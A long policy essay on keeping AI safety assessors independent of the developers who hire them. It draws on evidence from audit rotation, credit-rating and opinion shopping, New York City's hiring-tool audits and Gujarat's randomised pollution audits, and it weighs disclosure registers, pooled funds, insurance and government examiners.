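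The largest of these studies of the EU reform points towards firm rotation instead. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, analysed 6,103 annual audits in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022. Auditors must list "key audit matters", the issues that needed the most attention. These lists changed considerably when a new firm took over, but hardly at all when only the partner changed. Federsel also cites an Italian study by Horton and colleagues (2021) in which only partner rotation improved audit quality.

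Both findings can be true, because a new firm may look in different places without catching more errors. Looking in different places still has some value in AI, since a developer that has faced the same tests for years knows which parts of its work nobody examines.

### Does a newcomer ask harder questions?

Supporters of rotation expect a new assessor to be more sceptical than one who already knows the client. Bowlin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers* (2015). They paired students anonymously over a computer network, one acting as a company's manager and the other as its auditor. The manager chose aggressive or conservative reporting and could make true or false claims about that choice. The auditor chose a cheap or an expensive audit. The cheap audit was the auditor's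 best choice if the manager had reported conservatively and the worst if the manager had reported aggressively.

The researchers asked some auditors to judge how likely the manager was to be honest, and others how likely the manager was to be dishonest. Some auditors kept the same manager, while others had to rotate. Posner gives the results:

| Question put to the auditor | Rotation? | Low-effort audits | Aggressive reporting met by a low-effort audit |
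|---|---|---|---|
| Is the manager honest? | No | 64% | 33% |
| Is the manager honest? | Yes | 53% | 23% |
| Is the manager dishonest? | No | 54% | 25% |
| Is the manager dishonest? | Yes | 64% | 38% |

Rotation helped the trusting auditors and harmed the suspicious ones. According to the researchers, this is because people who know they won't stay long feel less able to judge whether someone is lying, so they don't act on their suspicions. The percentages date from 2015, and Bowlin and colleagues published a one-page correction to the article in 2024.

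An AI assessor looking for concealed problems is like the auditors in the suspicious group, so the result counts against frequent rotation. But the managers in the experiment couldn't choose their auditors, so it tested whether strangers are more sceptical and left out the fear of losing a client. That fear is the main reason for rotating AI assessors.

### The client still picks the successor

A rotation rule gives a developer a respectable reason to look for a new assessor every few years. The developer can then sound out several candidates and hire the one that seems most accommodating. Without the rule, a developer that wants to replace a strict assessor has to dismiss it, and people may ask why.

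A company can also use a change of auditor to get a smaller examination. De Jong and colleagues found a Dutch company that told its shareholders it had used the rotation to cut the audit's scope to the required minimum. Price competition could also lead to smaller examinations. Among the 25 companies in Amsterdam's main share index, audit fees fell by an average of 9.4% in the new firm's first year, while they rose by 16.3% at other Dutch listed companies. Audit firms apparently gave discounts to win famous clients, although a first-year audit needs more work.

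Rotation also takes a lenient assessor away from a developer that has found one. This helps only if the developer can't easily find another or get the old one back. Suppose terms last three years and an assessor may return after three years away. A developer that knows two lenient assessors can alternate between them indefinitely. If assessors must stay away for four years, the developer needs a third. The EU's ten-year terms and four-year absence let a company alternate between two firms in the same way.

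*Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that partners in China who returned to former clients tended to treat them more favourably. CUHK Business School has also pointed to close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors, which could make a newcomer reluctant to expose a predecessor's mistakes. Chinese companies have obtained more favourable opinions by changing partners within a firm, so even partner rotation can allow opinion shopping if the client has a say in who comes next.

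### A term the developer can't cut short

Under a protected term, the developer appoints an assessor for, say, three years and can't end the engagement early or renew it, so it can't threaten the assessor with dismissal. The contract would also have to fix the fee and the assessor's access in advance, so that the developer couldn't use either to apply pressure. Someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, would need the power to remove an incompetent or dishonest assessor.

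In the liability example, yielding was worth $1.5 million to an assessor that hoped for three more years of work at $1 million a year. Under a protected, non-renewable term, the developer has no future fees to offer. But other developers may avoid an assessor with a reputation for being difficult. If refusing lowers the assessor's chance of winning its next three-year engagement by 20 percentage points, yielding is still worth $600,000.

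At a 5% chance of exposure, the assessor would have to stand to lose $12 million for honesty to be in its financial interest, down from $30 million without the protected term. The assessor has $20 million, so it could now pay a penalty large enough to deter it. The protected term makes liability more effective, but it doesn't stop an assessor from courting its next clients.

### Six developers and four assessors

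Suppose six developers, A to F, each need one assessor, and only four organisations (North, South, East and West) are qualified. Each organisation can assess two developers at a time. Terms last three years, and an assessor cannot return to a former client for at least four years. Terms are staggered so that only two developers change assessors in any year.

| Developer | First term | Second term | Third term |
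|---|---|---|---|
| A | North, years 1–3 | East, years 4–6 | South, years 7–9 |
| B | South, years 1–3 | West, years 4–6 | North, years 7–9 |
| C | East, years 2–4 | North, years 5–7 | West, years 8–10 |
| D | West, years 2–4 | South, years 5–7 | East, years 8–10 |
| E | North, years 3–5 | East, years 6–8 | South, years 9–11 |
| F | South, years 3–5 | West, years 6–8 | North, years 9–11 |

The schedule works, but nothing makes the developers follow it if they choose their own assessors. In year 4, developer A could pick South, East or West, since each has a free place. In year 7 it could still choose between South and West. If West has become known for mild reports, A will prefer West.

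A protected term isn't enough to free North from commercial pressure. In year 2, North can write a harsh report on A without losing A's fees, but the report could put off E, which will choose its assessor for year 3, and C, which will choose one for year 5. In such a small market, every developer is a current, former or possible future client. An outside body that assigned the assessors could remove this pressure.

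The schedule is also fragile. If a developer bought West, the other three assessors would have six places between them, all full. The two developers due to change in a given year could only swap assessors with each other, and three years later they would have to swap back, which would break the four-year rule. The regulator would then have to grant exemptions or leave a developer without an assessor.

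Experience in Europe suggests that regulators shouldn't count on rotation to bring in more assessors. The EU hoped its reform would help smaller audit firms compete, but *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) describes a significant fall in the number of auditors and firms, with a few large firms still dominant. Bidding for work costs money, and large firms can better afford to lose a bid.

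### When staff change sides

Rotating firms does nothing about an individual assessor who hopes for a job at the developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods. Someone leaving an assessment firm would have to wait before joining a company the firm had examined, and someone leaving a developer would have to wait before assessing it. Sarbanes-Oxley has a narrow version of the first rule, which bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

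Few people have the skills to assess AI systems, and many of the best-paid jobs are at the developers, so researchers might avoid assessment work if such a rule closed off those jobs for long. A ban limited to the developers a person had assessed would deter fewer researchers than an industry-wide ban. People who move from a developer to an assessor may only need to be kept off their former employer's case, since their inside knowledge could be useful in other assessments.

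The rule also needs to cover takeovers, such as the takeover of Goodfire that OpenAI reportedly considered. If the waiting period bound each researcher but a developer could still buy the whole organisation, the largest possible reward would remain.

### How much familiarity is independence worth?

To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose an assessor misses 30% of serious problems in its first year with a developer and 15% in each later year. Assessors on three-year terms would miss 20% on average. A permanent assessor would miss only 15% after its first year, but it may play down some of what it finds to keep the work. If the rotating assessors report everything they find, rotation is better once the permanent assessor plays down more than about 6% of its findings.

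If a newcomer needs three years to learn the job, as the Italian earnings figures suggest, an assessor on a three-year term spends the whole term learning. Rotation would then be better only if a permanent assessor played down more than about 18% of its findings.

Nobody has measured how long an AI assessor takes to get to know a developer. Developers replace their models and tools quickly, so some of what an assessor learns soon becomes useless. But it also takes time to learn which records are reliable and who really makes the decisions, and that knowledge lasts longer. Terms of five or six years, with a new team leader halfway through, seem safer than three-year terms, though the audit studies don't support any exact number.

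One theoretical argument for rotation applies more to AI than to ordinary auditing. Gietzmann and Sen (2002), as summarised by Cameran and colleagues, concluded that regulators should require rotation only in thin markets where a few clients are very important to the auditor. Frontier AI is such a market, but it also has few assessors, which would make rotation harder to arrange.

A hand-over file would reduce the loss of knowledge. For AI, it could contain the test code, unresolved problems and access requests the developer refused. The developer's confidentiality terms would have to allow this. One respondent to the Dutch survey objected that too elaborate a hand-over defeats the purpose of a fresh look. The new assessor could address this by writing its own plan before opening the file.

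Each developer could instead have two assessors whose terms overlap, so that a new assessor always works beside one that knows the company. Six developers would then need twelve assignments instead of six. At two developers per assessor, that takes six qualified organisations, and the schedule above has only four.

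## Would disclosure expose shopping?

Liability and rotation change an assessor's incentives, while disclosure gives outsiders information they can use to give less weight to a sign-off the developer shopped for. A law could require the developer to disclose at least four different things, but in the five-assessor example most of them would leave the refusals hidden.

| What the developer discloses | What a reader learns about the five assessments |
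|---|---|
| Conflicts and fees | The developer paid the assessor that passed the model |
| The full report | How that assessor reached its conclusion |
| Dismissals and disagreements | Any refusal by an assessor that the developer had formally appointed and then dropped |
| Every engagement begun, including abandoned ones | Four other assessors started work, and all four refused |

### What four refusals are worth

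Each assessor had a 90% chance of passing a safe model and a 20% chance of passing an unsafe one, and the model was equally likely to be either. A pass picked from five assessors then left about a 60% chance that the model was safe. Now suppose the reader also learns that the other four refused.

A safe model gets one pass and four refusals, in any given order, with probability 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009. For an unsafe model, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.08192. (The pass could come from any of the five assessors, but that multiplies both numbers by five and makes no difference.) The chance that the model is safe is therefore

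0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.08192) ≈ 0.1%

The estimate falls quickly with each refusal:

| Refusals disclosed alongside one pass | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.1% |

Publishing the favourable report in full wouldn't expose opinion shopping, because the assessor that wrote it may be honest and thorough and may not know that anyone else looked at the model. Reporting dismissals wouldn't reliably expose it either, since a developer can hire five assessors for short trials and let four of the contracts run out.

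The 0.1% figure holds only if the assessors make their mistakes independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling to correct for shared errors. If the errors of n assessors have a correlation of ρ, they count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent assessors. At a correlation of 0.5, five assessors count as about 1.7, and adding more never raises the count above two. In the worst case, all four refusals come from the same faulty test and count as one. The chance that the model is safe is then 36%, still far below the 82% that a reader would infer from a lone pass.

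### Does it help to admit a conflict?

Disclosing who paid the assessor is easy and reveals no secrets. Brundage and colleagues want it to be mandatory. But experiments suggest that such disclosure can make advice worse.

The psychologists Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some of the advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough. An adviser may feel that a warning makes exaggeration fair, or may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect.

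Those advisers were strangers guessing about coins, with no career to lose and nobody checking their work. Professional readers may also be harder to fool. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) found that companies' new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to favour the company, and that investors demanded a higher return on bonds with inflated ratings. But an AI safety report will also reach non-specialists, and even an expert can't tell from a fee whether a particular assessor gave in to pressure. Disclosing a conflict does more good when a rule attaches consequences to it. American tax law, for example, doesn't let taxpayers rely on opinions from certain conflicted advisers to avoid penalties.

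Publishing the full report addresses a different problem, that of developers describing narrow findings as broad ones. The hiring software company HireVue commissioned an audit from a firm run by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of algorithms. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), which summarises an article in The Markup, the audit covered a narrow use of the software, HireVue presented it in a flattering way, and O'Neil declined to discuss the details. Readers with the full report could have checked the company's account against it.

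### When an auditor leaves

American securities law has dealt with opinion shopping mainly by making companies report a change of auditor. In a 1985 speech, an SEC official said the agency saw opinion shopping as "on the rise". Companies already had to announce an auditor's departure and supply a letter from that auditor. In April 1988, the SEC also made them report certain conversations they had with the new auditor in roughly the two years before hiring it, according to *CPA Audit Quality* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

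According to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*, the rule covers conversations about how to account for a particular transaction, what opinion the new auditor might give, or a dispute with the old one. This makes it harder for a company to get a promise from a friendly auditor and then switch. But the rule applies only to the auditor the company hires. If a company consulted five firms and hired the fifth, it would have to report its talks with the fifth, but investors would not learn about the four that refused.

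An American auditing standard from the same period addresses second opinions more directly. Under it, an accountant asked for a second opinion should seek the company's permission to consult its regular auditor. This lets the second accountant hear the regular auditor's objection, but does not disclose it to investors. The Treadway Commission, a private inquiry into fraudulent accounts, wanted managers to tell the board's audit committee when they sought a second opinion on a significant issue. A similar consultation rule for AI assessors would work only if their confidentiality terms let them talk to one another.

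The current rules on auditor departures are strict about form. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* advises companies to state whether there were disagreements even if there were none, to file the departing auditor's letter, and to repeat the disclosure to shareholders for two years. Under SEC staff guidance, the company must cover its two latest financial years and the months since. A typical notice, filed in 2008 and reproduced by PLI, announced a move from KPMG to PricewaterhouseCoopers with no reportable events and no earlier consultation of the kinds the rule covers.

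The departing auditor's letter is the most useful part of the disclosure, because the company can't write it. In 1988, regulators worried that a company might not file it. *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants* (Coulson, 1988), a memo by the SEC's chief accountant, records a request that the profession require former auditors to alert the SEC if the notice or letter was late. The AICPA (1988), the accountants' professional body, replied that it had asked a committee to consider requiring every auditor to notify the SEC. GAO reported that the SEC doubted it had the power to require this and that some accountants feared being sued. For AI, the developer and the assessor could each report the start and end of an engagement, so an engagement would stay hidden only if neither reported it.

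Other gaps took longer to notice. Minutes published by the Center for Audit Quality (1998) record a concern that an auditor could withdraw its report without resigning, and that the public might never find out.

These rules did not end opinion shopping. Lennox's figure of 17% of auditor dismissals comes from 1996 to 1998, when the rules had been in force for years. Opinion shopping may have been more common before 1988, but in 1989 GAO thought it too soon to judge the rules' effects, and there is no earlier estimate to compare with Lennox's.

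The accounting profession also used the disclosures to check auditors' work. From 1988, an audit firm reviewing another's work had to identify new clients whose previous auditor had resigned or reported a disagreement, and look at how the reviewed firm had handled the disputed issue. This raises q, the chance that someone discovers a bad sign-off, even if no investor reads the disclosures. An AI regulator could choose its back-checks in the same way, starting with models that an earlier assessor had refused to pass.

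Auditor-change rules are also backed by a filing requirement that an AI rule would lack. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a listed company can't meet its filing duties with a report in which the auditor rejects the accounts or declines to give an opinion. Every listed company therefore needs an acceptable opinion each year, and investors notice if one is missing. If an AI developer publishes no assessment, investors can't tell whether it was refused one or never asked for one.

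### Ratings that nobody published

Credit ratings come closer to the five-assessor problem, because an issuer could get a preliminary rating and then not use it. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models an issuer that can buy ratings from two agencies in turn and choose which to publish. In the model, the agencies are always honest and investors are fully rational.

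If investors know which ratings an issuer bought, the issuer has to publish them all. Investors assume that any rating it holds back is bad, because the issuer would gain by showing a good one. The regulator therefore only needs to make sure that everyone knows the ratings exist, and doesn't need to publish them itself.

If investors can't see which ratings an issuer bought, they can't tell whether a single good rating is the only one or the issuer is hiding a worse one. Rational investors therefore pay a little less for every asset with one good rating, so they aren't cheated on average. But some bad projects still get funded, and honest issuers also get the lower price.

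The same thing would happen with AI assessments. Suppose readers know that half of developers ask one assessor and half ask five, but can't tell which are which. They would give every model with a published pass a 69% chance of being safe. If they knew a developer had asked only one assessor, they would give its model 82%, so that developer loses 13 percentage points because readers can't distinguish it from those that asked five. Developers who don't shop therefore have a reason to support a rule that exposes those who do.

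The SEC proposed in 2009 that issuers disclose preliminary ratings, but never adopted the rule. Sangiorgi and Spatt report that the proposal lost priority when Congress left it out of the Dodd-Frank Act. The rules that took effect in 2015 apply only after an issuer has decided to buy and publish a rating, so they don't cover the ratings it abandoned. Disclosure of preliminary ratings, the remedy that best fits the theory, has therefore never been tested in this market.

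New York's attorney general tried a different remedy in a 2008 settlement that required the three main rating agencies to charge for preliminary ratings. In the model, upfront fees reduce shopping but don't end it, because an issuer will still buy another rating if the likely gain exceeds the fee. AI assessors' fees are no more likely to stop a large developer from shopping.

A disclosure rule for AI would also have to apply before a model's release, or the refusals would come out only once the model was in use. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond.

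A duty to disclose everything could also discourage testing. Sangiorgi and Spatt discuss an earlier model in which some sellers choose not to test their product if they would have to publish the result. A safe AI model has a 41% chance of at least one refusal from five assessors, so a cautious developer might prefer to ask only one. But one refusal need not hurt the developer if readers see all the results. With four passes and one refusal, the chance that the model is safe is 98%, well above the 82% for a single pass. Developers that expect to fail extra tests have the most to fear from them. The law could also exempt informal technical help, as long as the developer never cites it as evidence of safety.

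### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test of disclosure in AI. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and information about the audit is public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out these requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer commissions the audit and posts a summary on its own website.

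The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular result.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one may need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether their use is covered.

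An employer might also have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing bias could support a much larger discrimination claim. Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023) searched for audits from the city's 20 largest employers and from companies that AI auditors listed as clients, and found few. Some of those clients may have bought other services, but the result is consistent with selective publication.

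Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring tools are fair, or that employers with worse results decided the law didn't apply to them. Without a list of the audits employers began, nobody can distinguish between these explanations. The law requires disclosure of the most recent audit, so an employer could also commission several and stop when it got a result it liked.

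A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), shows that even the published audits were hard to collect. The researchers spent hundreds of hours gathering all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The city kept no central collection. Some employers and auditors erased each old audit by posting the new one at the same address, and one report vanished before the researchers saved a copy.

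They also found that missing data could hide a poor result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the true ratio is 0.70. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors also have some choice over dates, since they can leave out some historical data if they disclose the omission.

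Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the DCWP's work and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

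Local Law 144 is therefore a poor test of whether disclosure can work, because so little disclosure took place. It does show that a publication rule needs a clear statement of who must comply, a permanent public register and a regulator that reads the filings. The first requirement would be easier to meet for frontier AI, since a law could identify the handful of developers it covers by the size or capability of their models, without letting them decide for themselves whether it applies.

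### Trade secrets and security

Developers' main objection to disclosure is that an assessment may contain trade secrets and details that would help attackers, such as how the assessor got around a safeguard.

This is a good reason to keep parts of a report private, but a much weaker reason to hide that the assessment took place. A public register could list the assessor's name, the dates, the general subject and whether the assessor passed the model, refused or stopped early. That is enough for the 0.1% calculation. An entry might still reveal that an unreleased model exists, so the regulator could receive the entry immediately and publish it on the day the model is released.

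Complete reports could go to the regulator in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, with redacted versions for the public and full ones for company boards and sometimes regulators. But confidential filing makes outsiders depend on the regulator's diligence. The hiring audits were public, which helped the Comptroller's staff show that the DCWP had missed problems. If the reports are confidential, another body needs the power to re-read a sample of them.

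Redactions also weaken the argument that issuers will be forced to reveal bad ratings. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that this argument fails if publishing is costly, because a seller may then stay silent for innocent reasons. A developer with real trade secrets always has such a reason, and a reader who sees a blacked-out page can't tell whether it hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. The developer should therefore have to justify each redaction to someone who can read the missing text.

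The assessor can help if its contract lets it disclose that the developer cut material and say which conclusions depended on it. METR and Transluce already have versions of this right. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a standard label for important evidence, stating whether the examination was completed, what it was drawn from, and what the assessor left out and why. An assessor might write that it tested three of seven model versions because the developer withheld the other four. This prevents the developer from presenting a finding about three versions as a finding about all seven, without revealing how the models work.

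## Is it better if someone else appoints and pays the assessor?

Under liability, rotation and disclosure rules, a developer can still choose and pay its own assessor. A regulator could instead take that choice away. The best evidence on the possible effects comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists compared pollution auditors hired by factories with auditors the economists had assigned.

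### How factories bought their pollution audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered certain highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit, because government inspections seemed to have failed. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could cancel a dishonest auditor's certificate. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

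But in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that audit prices were too low to cover honest work. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants under this system reported paying 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

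Rotation and the threat of losing a certificate did little to stop this, because few people checked the auditors' work and each plant still picked its next auditor.

### The experiment

The researchers and the board tested a different system in a trial of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old one.

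| Part of the reform | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it |
| Payment | A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Back-checks | Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks |
| Pay for accuracy (2010 only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

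Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees under the accuracy payments, but an auditor that fell from the top half to the bottom quarter lost a third of its pay.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also visited plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. For soot and dust, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit. Most of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

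The pattern was similar across all the pollutants:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit in back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit in auditors' reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Approximate share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The last row is the second divided by the first, so it is only a rough guide. Duflo and colleagues measured the change differently and found that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

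Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that hired them, so the new system didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, another survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate nearly in half, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

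The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and they had the most to lose from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

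Honest reports thus changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. AI developers face much less regulatory pressure, and the Belfer Center found few public responses to the risks that evaluators reported.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested the reform as a whole because there were too few plants to test each part separately. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who appointed the auditors and how much from changing who paid them.

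Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution at the plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the others, just as the accuracy payments began. This suggests that the payments helped, though something else might have changed at the same time. But auditors in the new system had been reporting more pollution since the first season, so the rest of the package must have had some effect without the payments.

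The evidence for back-checks is weaker. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one of these plants became more accurate. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have helped, since an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money and still invent readings.

The researchers also argued that the parts depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. If auditors had been randomly assigned but not paid a fair fee, they could not have afforded to take the measurements. The results are therefore good evidence for the combination, but not for an AI scheme that pools the money and leaves out the checks.

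The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. The auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. A back-check of an AI assessment can confirm that the assessor ran a test correctly, but without agreed standards it can't show whether that was the right test.

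Gujarat kept the reform. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random since 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

India's national audit rules of 2025 follow the experiment less closely. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* explains that they also provide for random assignment. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that they leave fees to later guidelines and don't address the conflict of interest that payment creates.

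### The American plan to assign credit raters

The United States came close to a similar reform for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to stop banks from shopping for ratings (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate*, 2010).

The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) describes a plan in which a new board, with investors in the majority, would choose the agency that gave each CDO or similar security its first rating. The board could use a lottery or a rota, and it would give more work to agencies with better records. It could not consider which agency the issuer preferred, though the issuer would still pay the fee.

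The issuer could also buy further ratings, as long as it didn't pass them off as the assigned one. If investors can always see the assigned rating, they can rely on it and ignore any others. The same would be true if an AI developer bought extra assessments.

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Conferees bearish on Franken's Wall Street reform plan* (2010) reported that House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a two-year study. Congress told the SEC to adopt Franken's system after the study unless it found a better one, but also let the SEC decide what rules were necessary or appropriate.

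In December 2012 the SEC sent Congress a report comparing assignment with two alternatives. One would expand a programme that gives information to agencies the issuer hasn't hired, and the other would change how agencies are paid. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the report recommended holding a roundtable. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* dates the roundtable to May 2013. The SEC never created the board.

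Standard & Poor's had warned that assigning rating agencies would reduce competition and make investors think the government endorsed the ratings, according to International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*. Senator Christopher Dodd, who wrote the main bill, thought the idea had merit but needed more study. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued that agencies would stop improving their methods if better methods didn't win them customers. It also argued that ratings are opinions protected as free speech.

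Standard & Poor's had an obvious interest in keeping the old system, since it had issued about 39% of the outstanding ratings of such securities. But its warning about government endorsement applies to AI too. People might trust a model too much because a public body picked its assessor. The amendment would have required a disclaimer on every assigned rating, though readers often ignore disclaimers.

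The concern about methods is reasonable if every agency gets the same share of work. Franken's board could have rewarded accurate agencies, because it could have seen which securities later defaulted. AI catastrophes are too rare to provide a similar record, so a body that assigns AI assessors would have to judge the assessors mainly by back-checks.

The plan stalled without a trial, so nobody found out whether these objections were right or how well it would work. The stalled plan does show how hard such a reform is to pass.

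### Four ways to do it in AI

An assessor with a protected term still has to attract its next clients. If developers have no say in who assesses them, pleasing them earns the assessor no future fees. The assessor then has a reason to please whoever makes the appointments, so whether this arrangement is better depends largely on who that is.

The main proposals for AI leave some details open. This table shows how each would most naturally work.

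| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund | The fund depends on the companies its assessors examine |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, from the developer's premiums | The insurer, but the developer can change insurers | The insurer wants the developer's business |
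| Government examination | A public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The agency | Politicians may want a particular result |
| Industry standards body | The body | Probably its member companies | The body's board | The companies under test may control the board |

### A fund that developers pay into

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, but they seem to have used total capital spending, so the true figure would be lower. Even $10 million would buy 16 limited audits at the top of Brundage and colleagues' price range.

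An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate and could report interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie also want sanctions for companies that retaliate.

The weakness is that developers could still control the money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. The founders could then influence who runs the fund and which assessors qualify.

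Suppose six developers each pay $30 million a year into a fund for assessors. If one leaves in protest at a harsh report, the fund loses a sixth of its income and can probably carry on. But if all six leave over a demanding new test, the fund may not survive. Pooling therefore protects assessors much better from one angry client than from the industry as a whole. A law could reduce the risk of withdrawal by making contributions compulsory and fixing the amounts several years ahead.

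### An insurer with its own money at stake

The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, criticises plans that let developers choose and pay licensed verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that has to pay for accidents would want an honest assessment of how likely they are.

Having an insurer appoint and pay the assessor works only if courts would make developers pay for the harm, since otherwise the insurer would have no claims to pay. The insurer also cares only about losses up to the limit of its policy. Suppose the policy covers $1 billion and an accident would cost $100 billion. A safety measure that reduced the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save the insurer $10 million on average and society as a whole $1 billion. The insurer wouldn't insist on the measure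 if it cost $20 million.

Developers could also shop for insurers. If five insurers estimate the danger, the one that underestimates it most can offer the lowest premium. Unlike an assessor, that insurer eventually pays for its mistake, but it may take a long time to discover it. If each of six developers had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, an insurer that covered all six would wait about 17 years on average for the first one, and its prices might be based on a guess until then.

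Insurers would get some data sooner from smaller accidents, but a developer that rarely leaks customers' records could still build a model that helps someone make a weapon. Koivula and Tlaie see insurance discounts as a useful incentive for assessment, but acknowledge that AI risks are much harder to insure than car accidents because they are global and systemic. Compulsory insurance therefore looks more promising for common, moderate harms than for the disasters that worry AI safety researchers most.

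### Government examiners

A government could employ the assessors, as bank regulators do. They wouldn't need the developer's fees, and a law could give them access that the developer couldn't withdraw. Without such a law, a public agency has to ask the developer for permission. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly kept new models from the UK's AI Security Institute.

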